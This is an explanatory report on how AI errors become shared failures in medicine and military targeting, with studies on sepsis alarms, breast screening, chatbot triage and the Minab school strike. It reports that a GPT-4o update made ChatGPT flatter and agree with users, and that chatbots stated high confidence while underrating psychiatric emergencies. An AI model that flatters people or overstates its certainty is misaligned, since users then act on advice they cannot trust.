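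Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models may choose the same one without sharing a flaw. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by checking how often other models chose the same answer. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and scored each pair's agreement, where 0 is no more than chance and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how alike the models' writing was, using a compression program that saves more space when two texts share patterns. Pairs with the most similar writing averaged 0.167, and those with the least similar averaged 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore reduce shared mistakes considerably, but it doesn't remove them.

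Shared mistakes also make majority votes among models less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote may also have lost accuracy because weak models outnumbered the best one.

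Chen found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.3%. On 79 science questions, at least one model always found the right answer when the models could choose from a list, but every model failed ten of the questions when they had to write their own answers. Doctors and officers don't usually give a chatbot a list that contains the right answer, so multiple-choice tests may understate the danger. The counts are small, though, and an error in the answer key would also look like a shared failure.

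Other reported correlations are harder to interpret. Spiro (2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) asked three older models to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the shared outcome pushes the models' errors in the same direction. Three models that gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure.

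The strongest challenge to these measurements comes from *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026). Two models with nothing in common will still tend to fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones, so their errors will be correlated. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for difficulty on the two tests Kim and colleagues had used, most of the extra correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also adjusted for difficulty, using its own method across 62 tasks, but the correlation within one group of models fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

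Researchers estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, the question just looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the correlation seemed to vanish. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They say they can't tell which explanation is right.

When every program misses the same tumour, a second program won't help the patient, whatever the cause. But the cause matters when judging whether human error is the larger danger. Doctors would probably also have missed a tumour that is simply hard to see, but a doctor might have caught one that the programs missed because of a shared flaw in their training data.

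Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, studied medical images directly. They tested 11 publicly available image models on tasks such as outlining polyps and brain tumours, and counted roughly the worst third of results as failures. Then they used the bracket from the variance formula to calculate how many independent models a group of *M* was worth:

effective number = *M* ÷ [1 + (*M* − 1)ρ]

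On average, groups of four different models were equivalent to between 1.56 and 2.92 independent models, depending on the task. These were research models, not products that hospitals buy, but products from four brands may not give a hospital four separate opinions either.

### Shared data, updates and clouds

Models that make different mistakes can still fail together if they depend on the same data or supplier. Two rival programs could both have misidentified the school in Minab as a military building if both had used the outdated database.

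Companies that run a model on their own servers can change it for all their customers at once, which can spread both faults and corrections. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot too eager to flatter and agree with people. Competing models can also fail together if they rely on the same supplier. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, cut users off from both ChatGPT and Claude, so anyone who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

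The best-measured failure shared across hospitals came from a faulty software update, not from AI. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out an update to Falcon, its program for protecting computers, that crashed Windows machines around the world. Staff had to repair each one by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used internet scans to look for disruptions at 2,232 American hospitals and found them at 759, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitors and systems for viewing medical images. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than 48 hours.

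In the study, an average of six connections for sharing patient records failed each day during the two weeks before 19 July, with a standard deviation of 3.7. On 19 July, 128 failed, about 33 standard deviations above the average. Independent failures would practically never produce such a day.

Tully and colleagues measured lost services, not injuries, so their figures can't show how many patients came to harm. A faulty AI update could also be harder to notice than a computer crash, which everybody sees and which makes the hospital switch to paper. If an update made a program miss more strokes, doctors might unknowingly keep using it for months. It would probably do less harm per hour than a loss of records, but the harm could continue for much longer.

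ECRI (2026), an American patient safety organisation, ranked misuse of AI chatbots first on its annual list of health technology hazards. Hospitals' lack of preparation for "digital darkness", a sudden loss of electronic systems and patient information, came second. The ranking reflects expert judgement and doesn't estimate how likely either event is. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that when a successful cyberattack forces a hospital onto backup procedures, they last 24 days or more on average. *When disasters strike the emergency department* warns that failures can spread through a hospital's connected computer systems, and that a power cut may disable lifts, communications and critical care equipment.

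A reply to *AI demands unprecedented reliability* suggests a principle from nuclear engineering, that the last safeguard should be simple and work even when the other systems fail. Some reactors have a concrete floor that needs no power and is shaped to catch and separate molten fuel if every cooling system fails. A hospital's equivalent would be paper charts and enough doctors who can still read a scan without AI.

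### Can errors cross from one field to another?

The polycrisis argument holds only if trouble in one field makes trouble in another more likely. Errors could do this if a person or program copies them. The false diabetes diagnosis in the London man's record spread to the eye-screening service but stayed within medicine. An insurer's program might read such a record and raise his premium, or a benefits office might use it to judge his fitness for work, but both possibilities are conjecture.

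Errors about individuals usually won't cascade, because their number will shrink as they pass from one system to the next. Suppose AI tools write a million summaries and 1% contain a false diagnosis. If programs in other fields read one in ten of those 10,000 summaries, and one in ten of those readings leads to a wrong decision, 100 people suffer a second harm.

A chatbot's error about a public event is more dangerous because the same answer can reach everyone who asks. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the chatbot Grok gave contradictory answers about whether a fabricated video of a wrecked airport was real. Audits have also found chatbots giving wrong information about voting. These two kinds of error have been documented separately, but they could combine if a missile attack or disease outbreak came in the last week of a campaign. A chatbot might wrongly say that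 the attack had closed polling stations, or that the outbreak had spread to a city where nobody was ill, and some people might stay at home. That combination is conjecture, and so is the idea that it could keep enough people away to change a result.

People don't always adopt an AI model's errors, either. Spiro looked at 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The forecasts moved towards the AI models' predictions, but they also moved towards the truth, and after adjusting for that, Spiro found no clear AI influence. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and they have more time to check than voters in an emergency.

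### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could start by running the diagnostic programs that hospitals buy on the same set of scans and having doctors read those scans unaided. They should publish the share of diseases that every program misses, as well as the correlation between each pair of programs' errors. If every program misses the same 2% of tumours, a test with 2,000 tumours would turn up about 40 of them. If the doctors also miss nearly all of those 40, the programs have added little shared risk. If the doctors catch most of them, the programs share a weakness that buying another brand won't fix.

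Regulators would also need to know which model, version, data source and cloud service each hospital uses. A count of past failures can't replace that information. If one shared fault has a 1% chance each year of stopping all 1,000 hospitals, there is a 95% chance that it won't do so in the next five years, so a record without failures would provide almost no reassurance. Hospitals could also extend the switch-off test for diagnostic software by switching off a shared service and recording what else stops working.

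Investigators could test whether errors spread between fields by taking AI mistakes that hospitals have already corrected and searching for uncorrected copies in the records of insurers, employers and benefits offices. If they traced several thousand mistakes and almost none had led to a wrong decision elsewhere, this part of the fragility view would be much weaker.

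## How much harm can medical AI errors do?

The harm from a shared error depends on what the program does. A missed tumour may take years to kill a patient, while an inaccurate surgical guide can cause injury in seconds. The evidence is also stronger for some programs than for others. Researchers have tested AI-assisted breast screening on more than 100,000 women, but nobody has counted how many patients chatbots have harmed.

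### Image reading

Programs that read scans can miss disease or mark healthy tissue as suspicious, sometimes because they have learned to rely on the wrong clue. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a program to find pneumonia on chest X-rays and found that it could identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. Since pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at another, the program could score well partly by recognising the hospital. It did worse on X-rays from a hospital outside its training data.

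The best evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, the program scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI, compared with 5.0 per 1,000 screened without it. False alarms barely increased, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

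Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily save lives, because some of them would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, are a better measure because they include tumours the radiologists missed. Results published in January 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out a large increase. It hasn't yet shown whether fewer women die of breast cancer. It also tested only one program in one country, and a radiologist still read every mammogram, so it doesn't justify a clinic dismissing its radiologists.

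### Risk prediction

Epic's sepsis tool, which missed two thirds of cases, shows how a program can look accurate while giving doctors little new information. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The tool recalculated each patient's risk several times an hour from the hospital's records.

Researchers usually judge such a tool by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. One of the researchers said that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he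 considered imprecise (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Epic replied that its tool would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

The tool had looked better than it was, partly because it used doctors' antibiotic orders as a clue. A test on a patient's whole record therefore credits it with diagnoses that doctors had already begun to make. Researchers call this label leakage, because the answer has leaked into the inputs.

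*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how a sepsis prediction tool's accuracy changed with the timing of its scores, using data from 77,582 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.87 when scores from the whole stay were counted. It fell to 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 when scores after the doctor's first relevant test or treatment order were also excluded. At the hospital's alarm setting, the tool caught 79% of cases by the first measure and 20% by the last. The tool had less data early in a stay, which could explain some of the fall. But a separate study of 226 emergency patients also found that many alarms came well after the antibiotic order, according to Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022).

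Even so, the tool may have helped some patients. In a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients, those whose doctors received the alarm got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3 hours for the others (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's sepsis model used at 100+ hospitals has conflicting results*). They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The alarm also went to a pharmacist, who could have sped up antibiotics that a doctor already planned to give, so an alarm might save time even when doctors learn nothing new from it.

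Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, better than the first version at every site. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's setting could miss many patients. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after researchers published the critical study of it.

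### Surgical and implanted devices

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Surgeons work close to the brain and major arteries, so if the screen shows the wrong position, they have little time to correct the error.

Acclarent, which sold the device, announced in 2021 that its software would now use AI. In the roughly three years the device had been on the market before then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, with at least 10 people injured by November 2025. These figures come from a Reuters investigation that Tuoi Tre News carried as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Two patients who had strokes after damage to an artery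 are suing. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

The reports are unconfirmed and don't prove that AI caused the injuries. The FDA warns that such reports are often incomplete and that several may describe the same incident. Surgeons may also have used TruDi more often after 2021, and without the number of operations nobody can tell whether the injury rate rose. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the device or its AI to any injury. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it distributed the system but didn't design or manufacture it.

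Reuters' other examples are milder. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16, found only one missed event and no harm to patients, and traced some of the others to the way the data appeared on screen. Another report said that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, was labelling parts of the fetus wrongly. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said the report didn't indicate a safety issue. Reuters counted at least 1,401 FDA reports about devices on the agency's AI list between 2021 and October 2025, but only a small share of them, at least 115, mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

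Recalls are firmer evidence than these reports, because the manufacturer or the regulator has accepted that something needs fixing. A recall can mean a software correction as well as removal from the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the FDA's authorisation, roughly twice the share for all devices that reached the market by the same route. Devices without reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with those that had it.

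These figures don't show how many patients were harmed. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a device with a recall number, so one fault could appear several times, and an early recall could reflect a careless launch or a careful manufacturer. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked at a similar set of 903 devices and found 43 with recalls, half of which came more than 458 days after authorisation. The most common complaint about the recalled devices concerned how people used them, a kind of problem that laboratory tests of the software alone could easily miss.

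### Notes and insurance claims

Note-taking tools, often called ambient scribes, draft the medical record from the audio of a consultation. They can leave out a symptom, attribute it to the wrong person or add something nobody said. Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2024 that Whisper, a speech recognition program from OpenAI, had added made-up phrases or sentences to its transcripts of about 1% of the recordings they tested. The recordings were interviews, not consultations, and Whisper has since changed. But the Associated Press found that a medical scribe tool built on Whisper deleted the original audio, so a doctor who doubted a sentence had no recording to check. A made-up allergy might stay in the record for years and prevent the patient from getting the best antibiotic.

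In a survey ECRI published in August 2026, respondents had encountered AI scribes more often than any other AI tool. Of 124 respondents, 31% (about 38 people) said they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, and 9% (about 11 people) said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Most respondents worked in quality, safety, risk or compliance, so they probably hear about more errors than the average nurse. Another 35% didn't know whether they had seen a wrong output, and ECRI didn't ask how many outputs were right, so the results can't be used to calculate an error rate for any tool.

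Insurers' programs can harm patients whose doctors have made no mistake. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need nursing care after leaving hospital. A lawsuit filed in 2023 alleges that the company relied on these estimates to cut off care too soon, and that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were overturned. UnitedHealth says the program is a guide and doesn't decide coverage.

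Even if that figure is right, it isn't the program's error rate, since people mostly appeal when they have a strong case. According to the lawsuit, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If so, nearly all wrong refusals would stand, and the patient would either pay for care or go without. An insurer also saves money when its program underestimates how much care somebody needs, so it is hard to tell whether a low estimate is an error or the insurer's policy.

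### Chatbots for clinicians and patients

Chatbots can help clinicians catch mistakes. In 2025, OpenAI, which had an interest in the result, tested a program with Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The program read clinicians' notes during a visit and warned them of possible errors. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records judged that clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The effect on patients was less clear. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients later said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

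Patients who consult a chatbot at home have no clinician to catch its errors, and they may not know which symptoms matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches.

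The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the people without chatbots. Both groups of people did about equally well at choosing what to do. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

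Those models were already old when the study appeared, and newer ones may ask better questions. But higher scores on medical exams wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, because a model's exam results barely predicted how well people did when using it.

The health version of ChatGPT, a newer product, did badly on some emergencies. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested it in January 2026, when it ran on a GPT-5-mini model, and reported that it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 responses to just two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The chatbot underestimated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. It recommended emergency care in all 128 responses about strokes, severe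 allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta.

The chatbot recognised obvious emergencies but missed one that was still developing. In the asthma case, it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, although the test results pointed to impending respiratory failure. It also overestimated the urgency in 65% of responses about problems that a patient could safely monitor at home.

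Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same asthma and ketoacidosis cases to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original wording, which required the model to choose one of four letters, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, they underestimated it in 50%. In all of these free-answer errors, the models told the patient to see a doctor the same day, when the correct answer was to go to an emergency department at once. In many of them, the models also told the patient to go immediately if a certain symptom appeared.

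Whether such an answer is dangerous depends on what the patient does next. A patient who waits for an evening appointment may come to harm that seeing a doctor within an hour might have prevented. A test with a single message can't show how long the patient would wait, or what would happen if the chatbot asked a question and the patient answered it.

Patients can't rely on a chatbot to indicate when its answer is uncertain. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 cases in which a chatbot underestimated a psychiatric emergency. The chatbots stated high confidence in all 23 cases, and in 95.6% of their ratings overall.

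### If a sepsis alarm got worse and nobody noticed

Suppose a faulty update made the current version of Epic's alarm much worse at detecting sepsis. Nobody has reported such a fault, but the alarm is widely used, and researchers have measured most of the quantities needed to estimate the harm.

About 1.7 million American adults are hospitalized with sepsis each year, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 731 hospitals use the second version of its sepsis alarm. That is about 12% of the country's roughly 6,100 hospitals. If they treat 12% of sepsis patients, which may be an underestimate because Epic's customers tend to be large, they see about 100,000 in six months. Wong and colleagues tested the alarm in 2026 at a setting that caught 60% of cases. If that fell to 33%, roughly what the first version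 caught in 2021, about 27,000 of those patients would lose a warning they would otherwise have had.

Doctors would still diagnose most of these patients, but later. In the randomised trial, the alarm brought antibiotics forward by 0.7 hours. In the 2026 study, it came before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis by a median of between 1.4 and 7.1 hours, depending on the health system. A lost warning could therefore cost a patient as little as 0.7 hours or as much as 7.1. Between 7% and 12% of sepsis patients died in hospital in that study, so 10% is a reasonable round figure, and each hour of delay raises the risk of death by about 4%. That gives:

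deaths = 27,000 × 10% × 4% × hours of delay

The estimate is about 75 deaths over six months with the short delay and 770 with the long one. The six-month period is an assumption and could be too short, since the first version had been on sale for about three years when Wong and colleagues published their critical study. Over three years, the estimate rises to between 450 and 4,600 deaths.

The upper figure is based on the assumption that doctors would have acted on every alarm at once, which they surely don't when most alarms are false. The 4% also comes from observational studies, in which patients treated late may differ from the rest in other ways. Even 4,600 deaths over three years would be less than 0.5% of the deaths that Newman-Toker and colleagues attribute to misdiagnosis over the same period.

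This estimate compares a faulty alarm with a working one. Compared with having no alarm, the fault does harm only if the staff have come to depend on the alarm and watch their patients less closely. The fragility view and the view that human error is the larger danger differ on this point. Some patients of less watchful staff die who would have lived before the hospital bought the program, whereas a hospital whose nurses still check patients as they did before only loses the alarm's benefit.

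A hospital might not notice the fault from the number of alarms. If 20 of every 100 alarms are right, and the share of cases caught falls from 60% to 33%, then 11 right alarms remain. With the 80 false alarms, the total falls only from 100 to 91, a drop that could easily come from a quiet week. The hospital would do better to check each week how many patients with confirmed sepsis the alarm had flagged before a doctor acted. It could also run the old version silently for comparison, as the four health systems did when they introduced the new one.

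Finding out whether the alarm saves lives would take a larger trial than anyone has done. Hospitals could randomly silence it for some patients and compare death rates. If silencing the alarm delays treatment by three hours and raises mortality from 10% to 11.2%, researchers would need about 10,000 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 731 hospitals see that many such patients in less than two months.

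### If chatbots wrongly reassured people

Estimating the harm from chatbots takes more guesswork, because some of the studies that sound most relevant didn't follow patients. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* points out that a study of self-diagnosis with ChatGPT graded the answers but didn't measure how often anyone was misdiagnosed or treated late.

The calculation below covers only ChatGPT. The chatbot underestimated the urgency in 33 of 192 responses across all six emergencies that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested, which gives the 17% figure.

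| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People who ask ChatGPT about health each day | 40 million | OpenAI's figure, reported by ECRI |
| Share who have an emergency and haven't yet sought help | 1 in 10,000 | Assumed |
| Share of those whom the chatbot tells to wait | 17% | Ramaswamy and colleagues |
| Share of those who would otherwise have gone at once | 10% | Assumed |
| Share of those who die or become disabled because of the delay | 5% | Assumed |

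On these figures, 4,000 people a day consult ChatGPT during an emergency, and 680 of them receive advice to wait. Sixty-eight wait because of that advice, and three or four of those die or become disabled. That is about 1,200 people a year worldwide. If each of the three assumptions is off by a factor of three in either direction, the true number could be from about 50 to more than 30,000. The estimate is more useful for identifying missing facts than for predicting how many people will be harmed.

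It also counts only the people the chatbot harms. ChatGPT would correctly send the other 3,320 people to an emergency department each day. If 10% of them would otherwise have stayed at home, and the delay would have killed or disabled 5% of those, the chatbot would save about 6,000 people a year from death or disability, five times as many as it would harm. Bean and colleagues' trial gives some reason to doubt both numbers, since people with chatbots chose what to do about as well as people without them. The chatbots may have changed few decisions, or they may have improved some and worsened others.

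Harm could rise well above the yearly average, because one company can change the model for all its users at once. Suppose an update made ChatGPT more reassuring, so that it told 52% of people with emergencies to wait, as the health version did in the asthma and ketoacidosis scenarios. If the company took a month to notice, about 200 more people would die or become disabled than in a normal month, on the same assumptions. They would live in different countries and have different illnesses, so no hospital would see a cluster. Only the company could notice quickly, provided it tested each update on a large set of emergencies before release and kept testing afterwards.

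Several things limit the harm. Pain and breathlessness usually get worse, and many people will go to hospital whatever the chatbot's advice. Relatives may also insist that they go. The chatbot can be designed to list the changes that call for an ambulance, and to check for them before it offers any reassurance. A simple rule could send everyone who reports certain symptoms straight to emergency care, but this would cause more unnecessary visits. In a crowded emergency department, somebody with a harmless headache may delay the treatment of somebody with a stroke.

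Hospitals could begin to replace the assumptions with data by asking emergency patients whether they had consulted a chatbot and, if they agreed, reading the conversation. This would show how long people had waited and why, but it would miss anyone who died at home or who rightly stayed there on a chatbot's advice. A trial would have to follow these people too. Researchers could recruit people with asthma, diabetes or heart disease, who are likely to have an emergency eventually, and randomly offer some a chatbot and others a telephone line staffed by nurses. They could then use hospital and death records to compare how soon each group got help and how many people in each were seriously harmed.

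## How much harm can AI errors in military targeting do?

Targeting errors are harder to count than medical ones, because armed forces often don't know whom they have killed, or keep it secret. Estimates of the harm therefore depend on a few cases that investigators and journalists have reconstructed. The best documented is the American strike on a school in Minab on 28 February 2026.

### From intelligence to strike

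Military planners call the steps from information to attack the "kill chain". Intelligence analysts identify a site and record what it is, and imagery specialists examine pictures of it. Targeteers work out how to attack it and with which weapon. Lawyers check whether the attack would be legal, a commander approves it, and a crew launches the weapon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a report by Bloomberg journalists, the Maven Smart System is now used between the first intelligence and the later reviews. It combines more than 150 kinds of data into a single view for commanders.

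Militaries can use AI at several stages of targeting. Image recognition software finds vehicles and people in drone and satellite footage, and language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents. Albergotti reports that Maven can also suggest targets and help staff compare ways of hitting them, including the fuel and munitions each would need.

Planners usually select fixed buildings, such as barracks, by an older method. Albergotti's sources said that the Minab compound would have been a "deliberate target", chosen in advance, probably from a list that US Central Command had compiled over decades. If so, a program could have contributed to the error by passing on an old record, without itself misclassifying a school as a barracks.

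### The strike on Minab

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

In 2019, a US analyst noticed the changes and noted them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database as a 1980s system into which staff still enter much of the data by hand. Its automated replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its record.

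In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault on Iran. Planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets, according to The New Indian Express. In earlier wars, staff had needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took minutes. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with the other candidates, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

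People then reviewed the site at several stages and remained highly confident that it was military. Reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, The New York Times found that the reviewers had used satellite images about seven years old, which didn't show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image of a football pitch. The military's images may have been older or less clear than reported, or reviewers may have seen the changes and not understood them.

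Two further checks might have helped. The first is target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence behind a target. It is also unclear whether Central Command did this, though a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign.

The other is a review by civilian-harm specialists, who map where civilians live and work and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Such reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine after the 2021 Kabul strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut several of the specialists' teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team reportedly went from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. Nobody can be sure they would have spotted the school.

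On 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to more than 170:

- Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children.
- Thomas Massie, a Republican member of Congress, gave a figure of at least 156 and said that some reports put it at 170, according to Iran's Mehr News Agency. His breakdown includes at least 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents who had come to fetch their children, and a teacher's unborn child.
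- Iranian state media put the number at 168, in Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026).
- 72news.ru (2026), a Russian news site that draws on The Atlantic, gives more than 170.

Some of the difference may come from whether a count includes the unborn child and people who died near the school.

Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies or reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Changes to procedure are harder to find. Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm in October, and both houses of Congress have drafted provisions that would force the Pentagon to release its report on Minab, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November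 midterms*. Neither step restores the specialist posts that Hegseth cut.

### The dispute over blame

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Analysts had failed to recognise changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or not added it to the database. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so a simple search might have prevented the strike.

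The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September had worked on the Pentagon's own investigation. They agreed that the intelligence was out of date, but they also blamed Central Command staff who had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to catch such problems. The officials didn't know why the staff expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, and added that users often form their own ideas of what such software does.

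These accounts are compatible. People made the original error, and Maven may have worked as Palantir intended. But an officer who trusted Maven to check how old a record was may not have checked herself.

It is harder to say whether planners without Maven would have caught the error. Reviewers had missed the wrong classification several times before anybody was preparing 1,000 strikes in a few days, so slower planning might not have helped. But the rush left less time to request a new picture. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI programme, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

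No published American finding settles the matter. The Pentagon began its full investigation in March, and officials said in September that it had been almost complete for months. In October, sources told Bloomberg that senior officials wanted to hold the report until after the midterm elections. By 22 November, the government still hadn't given an official cause, according to 72news.ru. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN reported in July that a separate intelligence review had also been delayed.

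A United Nations fact-finding mission is the only official body to have published a finding. It concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that both this strike and another that day in Lamerd, which killed 22 people, were war crimes. The mission's report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes. The finding concerns American legal duties, so it doesn't settle how much Maven contributed.

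### How well Maven recognises targets

Maven began as a programme to recognise objects in drone footage. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Maven's first models correctly detected less than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. In 2024, Bloomberg reported figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps showing that human analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.

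These figures are old, and they don't distinguish between failing to notice a tank, which leaves it in enemy hands, and labelling a school bus as a tank, which may get children killed. For civilians, the important number is the share of things labelled as military that aren't, and the US military hasn't published it.

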